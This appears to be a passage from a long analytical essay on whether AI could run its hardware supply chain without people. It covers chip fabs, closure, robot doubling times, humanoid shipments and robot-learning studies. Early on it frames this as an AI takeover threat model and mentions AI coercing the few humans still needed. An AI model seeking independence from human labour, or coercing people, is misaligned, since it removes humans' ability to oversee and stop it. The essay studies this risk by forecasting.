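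Lee also doubted that automating the last fab jobs would be very profitable, since he wasn't sure that a fab would run much faster without people. Cotra expects most of the profit to come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply. Coleman's estimate that robots would add little to a working fab supports Lee's doubt, but it has no bearing on Cotra's point about building more fabs.

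Cotra and Lee disagree most sharply about how many people a nearly automated pipeline would still need. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough, with AI directing the people. Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread out. If a machine does 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there for the other 1 percent. People also climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces, and one worker cannot cover sites on different continents.

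The spread of sites alone makes a figure in the low thousands hard to reach. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about four staff, so doing that at each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers would take more than 20,000 people. Some of these suppliers are surely dispensable, but ASML makes only one kind of equipment for one stage of the pipeline.

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track how this number changes. If it fell to hundreds or thousands, each person who wanted to help AI take over, or whom AI could coerce, would matter much more.

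### Where the pipeline ends

Engineers use the term closure for the share of a self-reproducing system's parts and materials that the system can make itself. Closure was a central concern in a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from local material. Anything the factory couldn't make would have to come from Earth.

Even a small gap in closure adds up. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 99 percent of its own mass. Each copy needs one tonne of imports, so growing from one factory to 1,000 takes 999 tonnes of imports. Measuring by mass can also understate the gap, because if the missing 1 percent consists of computer chips and precision bearings, none of the copies will work without it. A stockpile of spare parts would eventually run out, and Cotra's definition requires the AI population to keep growing indefinitely.

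Producing AI hardware requires making much more than chips. An EUV machine needs precisely shaped metal parts, which other factories cut on machine tools. Those tools need steel and hardened cutting edges, which need mines and furnaces. The trucks and ships that carry materials between these places need engines, and the trucks also need tyres and roads. Saville (2026) traces the supply chain of AI datacentres to computer-controlled machine tools and warns that their operators are becoming scarce. A fab with no human staff would not be self-sufficient if people still cut the parts for its pumps.

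An AI population would not need farms, hospitals, schools or clothing factories, and it could use slower or less efficient chips if they were easier to make. The self-sufficient industrial system it needed would therefore be smaller than the world economy, though still much larger than the chip industry. Nobody has published a complete account of what that system would include.

When Collier asked how AI could automate so many small industries, Cotra answered that it would take a lot of general-purpose robotics. Programmers automated chess as a separate task, but later models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together from very broad training data. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with specialized machines doing the easy jobs and general-purpose robots doing the rest.

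Closure gives another reason to expect this. Engineers could design a special machine for each leftover job, but every new type of machine adds parts that the system must also make. A general robot that could do a thousand of these jobs would add only one set of parts. This supports the first claim's third premise more strongly than any single repair in a fab does, though engineers might reduce the problem by building many special machines from the same standard parts.

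### How quickly could robots multiply?

Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that once robots can do all physical work, their number might at first double in about a year. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

One method compares the value that factories add each year, V, with the value of their buildings and equipment, K. If all the output were new factories and equipment, the time to make as much capital as already exists would be

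T = K / V.

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so T is about 2.1 years. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.) Davidson and Hadshar adjust this result because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation ignores the cost of human labour. On the other hand, automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate for T is roughly a year or less.

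The calculation includes only manufacturing capital, but robots that had to supply themselves would also need mines, power plants and transport. If, for illustration, these doubled the capital but increased value added by only 50%, T before the adjustments would rise to about 2.8 years.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and AI as good as the best workers might double that, which would make the robot's work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn this back in five months.

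But to double their numbers in five months, robots would have to build new factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. This raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and they conclude in their appendix that initial doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years". One year is therefore towards the fast end of their range. The world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years.

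### Humanoid robots today

Companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). That is about five times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint Research put the total lower, at just over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and Smart Analytics Global estimated 19,100 (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026).

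In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and IDC has since raised this to more than 750,000. Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* gives IDC's figure for that year, so the new forecast implies that annual shipments will double about every 11 months. IDC therefore expects companies with human workers to expand robot production about as fast as Forethought thinks robots could multiply by themselves. However, growing at this rate is much easier from 18,000 robots than from 18 million.

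If companies ship 50,000 humanoids this year and double that number every year, they will have shipped more than 10 million by the end of 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036. If shipments double only every two years, the total will not reach 100 million until about 2045. These totals do not subtract robots that wear out. Cotra thinks a reasonably large AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, which would be easier to reach within her ten-year forecast than Lee's figure of 100 million to a billion.

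Robot production could grow quickly if the robots became useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers a surge in demand at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. It finds that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing reducer production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry bought reducers. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

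Even so, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If output reached 10 million and then doubled every year, manufacturers would pass 100 million robots about three years later, or six years after the surge began. That is faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years. But the scenario starts with robots that already work well, and hands with many more joints could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

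Lee told Asterisk that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen rapidly, and the average price has fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). At the new price, Forethought's payback time would fall from five months to about six weeks, but only if each robot did the work of six people.

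Today's robots are far from that. Denain and Rivière think most buyers want them for research or marketing, and Yeniçağ reports that Chinese government "robot schools", which train AI for physical tasks, account for some of the demand. Lee also said he would watch how easy the robots are to repair, which shipment figures don't measure.

### A forecast from 2023

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were far more pessimistic in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten steps that would all have to succeed before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave a 60 percent chance that engineers would invent cheap, good robots and mass-produce them by 2043, and a 46 percent chance that companies would massively increase the production of chips and power. Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The product of these two probabilities is 28 percent,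 and the product of all ten is 0.4 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps almost always gives a low result. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give 11 percent overall, while ten at 90 percent give 35 percent, so slightly underestimating each step can greatly change the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this problem and noted that such a forecast can also overlook alternative routes to the same result, or fail to raise the odds of later steps enough when earlier ones are assumed to succeed. For instance, AI that could cheaply learn almost any job would help design robots and plan factories, so success in the software steps should make the hardware steps much more likely.

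Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps were general enough to cover different routes, and that they had already assumed fabs and power plants would be built much faster than today. Their reply shows that they considered the problem, but their percentages may still be too low. Raising both hardware steps to 90 percent would increase the overall probability only from 0.4 to about 1.2 percent, because they rated other steps as less likely, such as running AI for less than $25 an hour (16 percent).

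The 0.4 percent estimate therefore does not apply to self-sufficient AI. A self-sufficient population would not have to compete with human wages or do every valuable job, but it would have to manage without human help. The estimate for robots is more relevant. Even this pessimistic forecast put the chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 at 60 percent, provided that the AI to control them existed.

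### Routes without conventional robots

Forethought expects many kinds of machines in many factories to reproduce as a group, each making parts for others, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Humanoids might be common at first because existing equipment suits the human body. Later equipment would not need to suit people, so more specialised machines could take over. If so, capable robots might be necessary to start a self-sufficient pipeline but not to keep it going.

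Lee, by contrast, expects specialisation to leave some work for people. A robot bolted to the floor can do its job if a person brings it the parts, and it is cheaper and easier to repair than one that walks. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job this way and hire someone for the rest. If so, ordinary commercial pressure could produce enormous growth without ever replacing the last human workers.

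A more radical route would skip both kinds of robot. Cotra suggests that AI systems much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Forethought calls its version of this stage nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small organisms can multiply quickly, with some bacteria doubling their numbers in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat doubling in days or weeks as the fastest that machines might multiply.

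These comparisons are weak evidence that anyone could build such machines. Bacteria and rats copy themselves, but they do not make chips or power plants, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that nobody can program a fruit fly like a computer. Their separate calculation from falling production costs is no stronger, because it gives final doubling times from a few days to less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fall.

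Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers can make aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He thinks machines that repair themselves like living tissue might require decades of work on an entirely different technology. Cotra finds it hard to rule out that superintelligent AI could discover such a technology much faster, and she considers this possibility separately from her reasoning about humanoids.

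If it succeeded, AI could produce its own hardware without capable robots, and the first claim would be false. The early laboratory work would still require manual labor, but people could do it, and the AI would no longer need them once the new machines worked.

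## Training robots on video of people at work

If specialised machines can't do every manual job in the hardware pipeline, general-purpose robots will have to do the rest. Video of people working is a promising source of training data for these robots. In several 2026 studies, robots performed better as researchers added more of this video, in one case up to 50,000 hours. But every robot also needed data recorded on robots, and most of the tasks were about as hard as moving a cup or folding a towel.

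### Why researchers want this video

To learn by imitation, a robot's control model needs examples that pair what the robot sees with the movement it should make. Most such examples come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Every hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time, as well as a robot and a prepared scene. It took 50 people a year to record the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known collection. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours.

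Egocentric video, recorded from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, is much cheaper. People can wear a camera while they do their normal work, and the web already has a lot of suitable footage. The Egocentric-100K dataset contains about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers. HumanNet, which draws on the web, has more than 800,000 hours of egocentric video.

This video also contains more activity per hour than robot data. Ma and colleagues found about 45,000 separate movement sequences in 100 hours of video, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. Robot data contains fewer because robot arms move slowly and often stand idle. The video shows many more homes, workshops and objects too.

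Video of people at work does not record touch or force, and a robot's hand has a different shape from a person's. The video also does not contain the robot's own actions, which researchers supply in two main ways.

### Labels from hand positions

The more direct way is to treat a person's hand as if it were a robot's gripper. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 50,000 hours of video in *Open-HumanWAM*, a project that shares many researchers with *HumanScale*.

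They started with about 104,000 hours of video and discarded clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped or nothing happened for a long time. From the remaining frames, they took the position and orientation of each wrist. Some headsets track these directly, and for web video, software estimates them from the picture. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, they expressed every position relative to the camera.

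The distance between the thumb and index finger shows how far a gripper should open:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Here d is the measured distance, and the other two values are reference distances for a closed and an open hand. If a closed hand measures 1 cm and an open one 11 cm, a gap of 6 cm gives g = 0.5, a half-open gripper. Eight numbers now describe each hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for the opening. A two-armed robot can use the 16 numbers for a person's two hands, and standard software calculates the joint angles that put its grippers in the right place.

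These labels made a large difference in simulated tests with unfamiliar backgrounds. A model that had learned only to predict video from 1,000 hours of footage later succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and training it for longer hardly helped. A model that also learned the hand movements for about half of the same footage succeeded in 35 percent.

In another comparison, *Open-HumanWAM* put hand positions from four video collections into the same coordinate system. This raised the success rate from 43 to 52 percent, although the model became no better at predicting video. Both results matter for the second claim, which assumes that scaling up training on video would produce capable robots. At least at this scale, better robot control depended on learning how the hands moved, and video prediction alone was a poor substitute.

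Tracking software can get the hand's position wrong, especially when an object hides the hand or the picture is blurred, and the errors may look plausible. Treating the hand as a two-fingered gripper also discards the movements of the other three fingers.

### Latent actions

The alternative needs no hand tracking. A latent action is a short code for what changed between two video frames. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, trained a model to produce these codes using 23,300 hours of egocentric video. It works as follows:

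1. An encoder, E, takes two nearby frames and compresses the change between them into 32 numbers, z.
2. A decoder, D, takes only the earlier frame and z, and tries to reconstruct the later frame.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction more accurate.

In symbols, with x₁ as the earlier frame and x₂ as the later one:

z = E(x₁, x₂), and the reconstruction of x₂ is D(x₁, z).

Each frame has 320 × 240 pixels, so a code of 32 numbers cannot store a detailed copy of the later frame. The decoder already has the earlier frame, so the code is most useful if it describes the change, such as a hand moving left while a cup rises. To test this, Xiang and colleagues took codes from one video and applied them to another. The predicted movement changed, but the scene stayed mostly the same.

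The codes can also capture changes that a robot should not copy, such as the wearer turning their head. Most of each picture is background, so a model can reconstruct the picture well while getting the hand slightly wrong. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in how each part of the picture moved. Without this penalty, the success rate in a simulated test fell from 89 to 78 percent, though the reconstructed pictures were almost as accurate.

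A person and a robot may also get quite different codes for the same action. In *SALA*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions such as "grasp the cup" to connect them. Training moved the code for each human clip towards the codes for robot clips with similar descriptions. The robot codes also had to contain enough information to recover the robot's recorded commands, which tied them to movements a robot can make. In simulated tests with varied scenes, matching codes by description raised the success rate from 37 to 49 percent, though this experiment used video of a different robot arm instead of human video.

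### Fitting the model to a particular robot

A model that predicts only latent actions can't move a robot's motors, so *LAPT-Scale* trains its control model in three stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the latent actions that follow in the human video from a scene and an instruction. The researchers then train the same model on 250 hours of recordings from the robot it will control, with the robot's real commands in place of the latent actions. Finally, they train it on demonstrations of each test task, using between 50 and 1,000 per task depending on the test.

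With hand-position labels, the change is smaller because people and robots share 16 numbers. *Open-HumanWAM* could go straight from human video to demonstrations on the robot.

Models trained on more human video needed fewer demonstrations. In simulation with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of video and 25 demonstrations per task succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a model trained on 500 hours and 50 demonstrations per task. Even with five demonstrations per task, the 5,000-hour model beat one trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video.

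Human video helped much less when the robot had no demonstrations of the test tasks. The researchers tested this by training a larger model on both robot and human data and giving it a picture of the result they wanted. Increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised simulated success from 2.8 to 11.5 percent. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised it only to 13.9 percent. Per hour, the extra robot data raised success about 13 times as much as the human video did.

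### What more video achieved

*EgoStudy* is the most cautious of the studies about what human video can teach. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours. The main results of the five studies are:

| Study | Human video | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 hours | Prediction error on new tasks fell 13% | Recordings from a real robot |
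| *LAPT-Scale* | 0 to 5,000 hours | Success rose from 55% to 85% | Real robot, 3 tasks |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 hours | Success with new backgrounds rose from 49% to 73% | Simulation, 50 tasks |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 0 to 45,938 hours, plus robot data | Success without demonstrations rose from 20% to 30.5% | Real robot, 20 tasks |
| *EgoStudy* | About 18 to 1,850 hours | Success rose from 38% to 44% in one model and from 40% to 45% in another | Simulation, 24 tasks |
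| *SALA* | 0 to 2,678 hours | Prediction error fell at each step | Recordings from a real robot |
| *SALA* | 10% to 100% of about 44 hours showing the test tasks | Success rose from 54% to 72.5% | Real robot, 4 tasks |

Prediction error measures how far a model's proposed movements are from those in a recording. It is easy to measure, but a small error at the wrong moment can make a robot drop something.

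In *HumanScale*, published in June, Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On 25 tasks that were not in those demonstrations, the model first trained on human video had about 20 percent less prediction error. More robot data did not consistently improve results on these tasks.

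The abstract also reports much larger gains on a real robot. After training on human video, the robot succeeded in 92.5 percent of attempts with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones, compared with 40 and 0 percent for the other model. But the other model was trained on neither human video nor the large robot collection, so the test shows only that human video is better than no such training, not that it is better than robot data.

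*Open-HumanWAM* made the missing comparison in simulation. When tested with new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for one trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Robot data was slightly better at 100 hours, and adding more of it kept improving the model. In *HumanScale*, results stayed flat as robot data increased, perhaps because new tasks are harder than new backgrounds.

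In *EgoStudy*, training on more human video cut errors by 10 to 20 percent in predictions of where the wrist should move. It did not consistently improve predictions of how the wrist should turn or what the fingers should do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these finer movements don't carry over because human and robot hands differ too much and the hand labels contain too many errors. This would be a serious limitation for repair work, which involves turning screws and fitting small parts.

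Each success rate in *EgoStudy* comes from 240 attempts. The gains of five or six percentage points are smaller than the margin of error of about nine points, so they could be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues had more success with video of the exact tasks they were testing. They kept the teleoperated demonstrations fixed at about 22 hours and added more video of people doing the same four jobs. Average success rose by almost 19 points, with a margin of error of about 15. In *SALA*, general video reduced prediction error, but the researchers did not test how much each additional amount raised success on a robot.

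This result fits well with the idea of AI directing workers who wear cameras. The workers' recordings would show the jobs that companies most want to automate, in the places where robots would have to do them.

### How certain is the LAPT-Scale result?

The 30-point gain in *LAPT-Scale* is the largest rise in success in the table of main results, and it comes from a real robot. The robot had to handle a mouse pad, headphones and a cup, and Xiang and colleagues gave it 20 attempts at each. They compared their latent actions with hand-motion labels and with codes from an existing latent-action model, DreamDojo:

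| Labels | 0 hours | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LAPT-Scale* latent actions | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |
| DreamDojo latent actions | 55% | 62% | 75% | 77% |
| Hand motion | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |

Every average rests on 60 attempts. If p is the success rate and n the number of attempts, the standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the result, is

s = √(p(1 − p) / n).

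At 55 percent, the standard error s is about 6.4 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends roughly 1.96 times s on either side, so the true rate is probably between 42 and 68 percent. For 85 percent, the range is 76 to 94 percent. The 30-point gain has a 95 percent margin of about 15.5 points, so chance variation across attempts is very unlikely to explain it. Longer training doesn't explain it either, since training longer without human video gave 53 percent.

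Smaller differences in the table are much less certain. The rise from 80 to 85 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is too small to show whether the last 2,000 hours helped. The eight-point lead over DreamDojo at 5,000 hours is also too small to be conclusive.

The fall from 75 to 55 percent with hand-motion labels is only slightly larger than its margin of 17 points. It also comes entirely from the cup task, where success dropped from 20 out of 20 to 8 out of 20. The other two tasks changed by one attempt each, in opposite directions. Xiang and colleagues suggest that errors in the hand labels built up as the amount of video grew. That is plausible, but one poor training run could produce the same pattern, and these margins do not account for differences between training runs.

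The models in *Open-HumanWAM* used hand labels and kept improving up to 50,000 hours, which is a reason to doubt that such labels generally stop helping at 5,000 hours. The researchers filtered and aligned their labels carefully, which may have prevented the problem. They measured the improvement in simulation, and nobody has compared the two kinds of label on a real robot at 50,000 hours.

The method in *LAPT-Scale* also used more than 5,000 hours of video. The model that produced the latent actions had already been trained on all 23,300 hours, and only the amount of labelled video for the control model changed.

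### Extending the curve

The *Open-HumanWAM* researchers fitted a simple formula to their simulated results:

SR = a + b log₁₀ H

SR is the success rate in percent and H is the number of hours of human video. The logarithm rises by one whenever H grows tenfold, so each tenfold increase adds b percentage points to the success rate. For their first model, b was 4.43 in familiar scenes, 15.88 with new backgrounds, and 10.24 when lighting, clutter and table height also varied.

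For new backgrounds, the reported success rates imply that a is about −4.5. At 10,000 hours, the most video used for this fit, the formula gives

SR = −4.5 + 15.88 × 4 = 59 percent,

which is close to the measured 58 percent. Ten times more video would give 75 percent and a hundred times more would give 91 percent. A hundred times more is a million hours, and *Open-HumanWAM* notes that the company Dyna Robotics has already reported training on that much.

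But the formula cannot hold much further. It gives 100 percent at about 3.8 million hours and an impossible 107 percent at 10 million. The curve has to flatten before then, and the results so far can't show where.

Alternatively, each tenfold increase in hours might multiply the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a fixed amount. To match the results at 100 and 10,000 hours, the odds would have to roughly double each time. This curve also passes fairly close to the results in between. It predicts 74 percent success at 100,000 hours and 85 percent at a million, similar to the straight line, but it would take about 10 billion hours to reach 99 percent. The two curves therefore nearly agree over the range of the data but give very different estimates of the hours needed to reach the success rates a factory would require.

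The slope also depends on the model. The researchers later built a better one, which predicts the coming video before choosing its actions. Its success with new backgrounds rose from 49.1 percent at 100 hours to 73.2 percent at 50,000. A line through these two results has a slope of only 8.9, so the forecasts are quite different:

| Hours of video | First model, new backgrounds | Better model, new backgrounds | Better model, lighting, clutter and table height also varied |
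|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 59% | 67% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 76% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 85% | 53% |
| 10,000,000 | 107% | 94% | 61% |

If these lines continued, the first model would overtake the better one at around 140,000 hours. But the steeper line would more likely flatten first, because the first model started with more room to improve.

The extra hours of video also have to show new kinds of tasks and places. When the researchers added video without this variety, the slope for new backgrounds was 4.7 points lower. So a million hours of people washing dishes would probably teach a robot much less than the formula suggests.

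### Why the curve does not forecast new tasks

Every point on the *Open-HumanWAM* curve is an average over the same 50 simulated tabletop tasks. The robot received 50 demonstrations of each task before the test, which used new backgrounds. The curve therefore predicts how well a robot will do familiar tasks in new surroundings.

The researchers' results on another benchmark show that success on the original 50 tasks is a poor guide to performance on other jobs. After training on 50,000 hours of human video, their better model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at those tasks in familiar scenes. On RoboDojo, a different set of 42 simulated tasks, the same approach averaged 14 percent, and only 1.5 percent on the tasks that had no demonstrations. Some RoboDojo tasks require memory or arithmetic, which more video of hands may not teach. The strongest recent models score higher on RoboDojo,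 and the researchers attribute much of their model's shortfall to its basic design, which has no dedicated parts for memory or reasoning.

Average success can also rise while a robot gets worse at some tasks. The *Open-HumanWAM* researchers tested a real robot on 20 tasks without demonstrations, with ten attempts at each. As they added human video, average success rose from 20 to 30.5 percent, but success at lifting a block fell from 80 to 30 percent. Success at shaking a bottle fell from 60 to 20 percent, then rose to 90 percent. With only ten attempts per task, some of these swings are surely due to chance, so the results are a poor basis for forecasting success at any single task.

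The mix of data also affected the results. When half of each training batch came from robots, success rose from 19 to 27 percent on the ten harder tasks but fell from 42 to 31 percent on the ten easier ones, and the overall average fell slightly.

### How close these tasks are to work in the pipeline

Automating the hardware pipeline requires robots that can replace a worn seal in an etching machine or connect the power in a data hall. Most of the tests in these studies took place at a table, with every object in view and a clear instruction. In those tests, the robot never had to find out what was wrong, remove a cover or work around another crew's pipes.

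The task most relevant to wiring was plugging a cable into a power strip. *Open-HumanWAM* tested four versions of its model on this task, and all 40 attempts failed. All 40 attempts to open a drawer and put something inside also failed. Both tasks were tested without demonstrations, so the results don't show that training on these tasks would fail.

After training on specific tasks, the same robot could do much longer jobs. In one run, it tidied a desk in 14 stages, including opening and closing two drawers. In another, it moved around a room collecting toys, bottles and clothes. Both runs are impressive, but a single run of each job doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

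Gear assembly in *SALA* comes closest to factory work. The robot had two hands with 22 degrees of freedom each and succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts. For this one task, Jin and colleagues used 9 hours of teleoperated demonstrations and 12 hours of video of people doing it.

Companies could repeat this for many jobs. A large chipmaker could probably afford to record 1,000 jobs, which would take 21,000 hours at 21 hours each. This might be a practical way to automate planned maintenance, where technicians repeat the same work on the same machines. But a robot that fails in a quarter of its attempts would still need people nearby.

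Unplanned repairs are harder to teach with video because nobody can record a fault before it happens. A robot would have to combine what it had learned from other jobs. The closest test of this is the set of 20 real-robot tasks without demonstrations, where the best average was 30.5 percent.

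## Robots that predict what will happen and then act

When a robot has no demonstration to copy, it could predict the results of various movements and choose the movement with the best predicted result. This requires a world model, which some researchers hope to train mostly on video. Researchers trained all of the main models partly on recordings of robots. So far, robots that plan with world models succeed in roughly half their attempts at tasks such as opening a door or lifting a cup.

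### Early versions

GPT-3, released in 2020, showed that a language model could learn grammar, arithmetic and some programming by predicting the next word. This suggested training a video model on a large part of YouTube to predict the next frame. To predict how an egg breaks or how paint runs, the model would have to learn some physics, and engineers could then use it as a general simulator. They would film a room and a paintbrush, and a robot would practise painting in the simulation.

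Researchers had already tried prediction on a smaller scale. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2016 to 2018, including Visual Foresight. These systems learned from robot experience to predict what the camera would see after an action, and used those predicted images to score possible actions. UniPi, from 2023, generated a video of the task, then inferred the actions from it.

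Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then used only 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the system could then grasp and move objects in new environments, though it needed intermediate goals.

### Large Video Planner

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, built a planner around a video generator with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. To open an unfamiliar door, the system works as follows:

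1. The generator receives a picture from the robot's camera and an instruction such as "open this door". It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, until it has a three-second video of a human hand turning the handle and pushing.
2. Software estimates the shape and orientation of the hand in every frame. Its estimates of the hand's position drift, so a second program reconstructs the scene in 3D and corrects them.
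3. Another program finds the robot finger angles that best match the human fingers.
4. The system converts the wrist's path into the robot's coordinates and calculates the arm's joint angles, and the robot carries out the movement.

With a robot hand, none of these steps needs recorded robot commands, but the generator was trained on many videos of robots. Chen and colleagues started from Wan 2.1, an existing video generator, and trained it further on short clips of people and robots handling objects. Robots appear in more than three-quarters of the clips.

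To test the generator on unfamiliar tasks, the researchers asked outsiders to photograph their surroundings and propose tasks that take a person three to five seconds. The proposals included flushing a toilet and tearing tape. Other outsiders removed blurry photos and simple tabletop tasks, which left 100. The generator made four videos of each, and annotators scored them:

| Result | Large Video Planner | Wan 2.1 |
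|---|---|---|
| Hand did not touch the right object in the right place | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Correct contact, but no complete task with believable motion | 28.0% | 44.6% |
| Task complete, with visible flaws | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| Task complete, with no visible flaws | 44.0% | 20.5% |

The extra training raised the share of videos showing a completed task from 39 to 59 percent. For 82 of the 100 tasks, at least one of the four videos succeeded. If every video had an independent 59 percent chance of success, that number would have been about 97, so the failures were concentrated in tasks for which the generator rarely produced a successful video.

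These scores are for videos. Robots attempted a separate, shorter list of tasks. A robot with a dexterous hand succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts. It swept a tennis ball into a bucket in five of five attempts, opened a door in six of ten, and opened a box in two of ten. An arm with a two-fingered gripper succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts at standard tasks and 13 of 40 with unfamiliar objects or scenes. On the same gripper tasks, the vision-language-action model π0 succeeded in 5 of 40 standard attempts and 1 of 40 unfamiliar ones, though Chen and colleagues used the released version without training it for their robot.

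Even when the video is right, errors in estimating the hand's position can make the robot miss. Each plan also takes several minutes to generate on one GPU. The robot then follows the plan without checking the camera again, so if a handle sticks, it carries on as if the handle had turned.

### RoboJEPA

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, avoided generating pictures. In their system, an encoder turns each camera image into features, which are numbers that describe every small patch of the scene in a more abstract way than pixels do. A predictor, g, then estimates the features one step ahead:

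ẑₜ₊₁ = g(z, a, s)

Here z stands for the features up to time t, a for the robot's actions and s for the readings of its own position. Feeding each prediction back into g gives the next one. This takes much less computing than drawing every frame.

A person sets the task with a picture of the result, such as a cup held in the air. The planner on the real robot then works like this:

1. It turns the goal picture into features.
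2. It samples 4,096 possible sequences of five movements and predicts where each would lead.
3. It keeps the 20 sequences whose predicted features are closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 10 or 15 times.
4. The robot makes the first two movements, looks again and plans afresh.

Zholus and colleagues trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and measured their error over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. The best results at each level of computing power followed the curve

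L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C).

L is the prediction error, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E is the error that no amount of computing removes. A, α and γ are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the errors of models of two larger sizes. On real-robot recordings, where errors are a little above 0.2, the predictions were off by 0.0006 on average. A formula that treated model size and the amount of data separately was off by 0.0014, and was also less accurate in simulation.

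The curve is accurate partly because it is nearly flat at this scale. For the real-robot recordings, E is 0.218, and the formula gives an error of about 0.23 at 10²² operations and 0.22 at 10²³, roughly the size of the largest training run. Zholus and colleagues think further progress will probably require more, and more varied, robot data.

RoboJEPA's predictor learned only from robot demonstrations, about 6,700 hours with recorded actions. The encoder had already been trained on video, and the researchers kept it fixed. RoboJEPA is therefore not evidence about what training on more video alone would achieve.

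Lower prediction error generally produced better planning. In simulated kitchens, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ training operations, and could do it while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Reaching around an appliance took between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target with fewer than about 10²² operations, even though any movement in the right direction counted as success.

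On a real arm, larger models were clearly better at two of the three tasks:

| Parameters | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The gains in grasping and lifting are too large to be due to chance, but the ten-point gain in pick and place could be, since Zholus and colleagues report only 30 attempts per task for each model. On that task, the vision-language-action model π0.5 reached 53 percent without this kind of planning. However, it had extra training on data from the same type of robot and received written instructions instead of a picture.

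### Would such a model understand the physical world?

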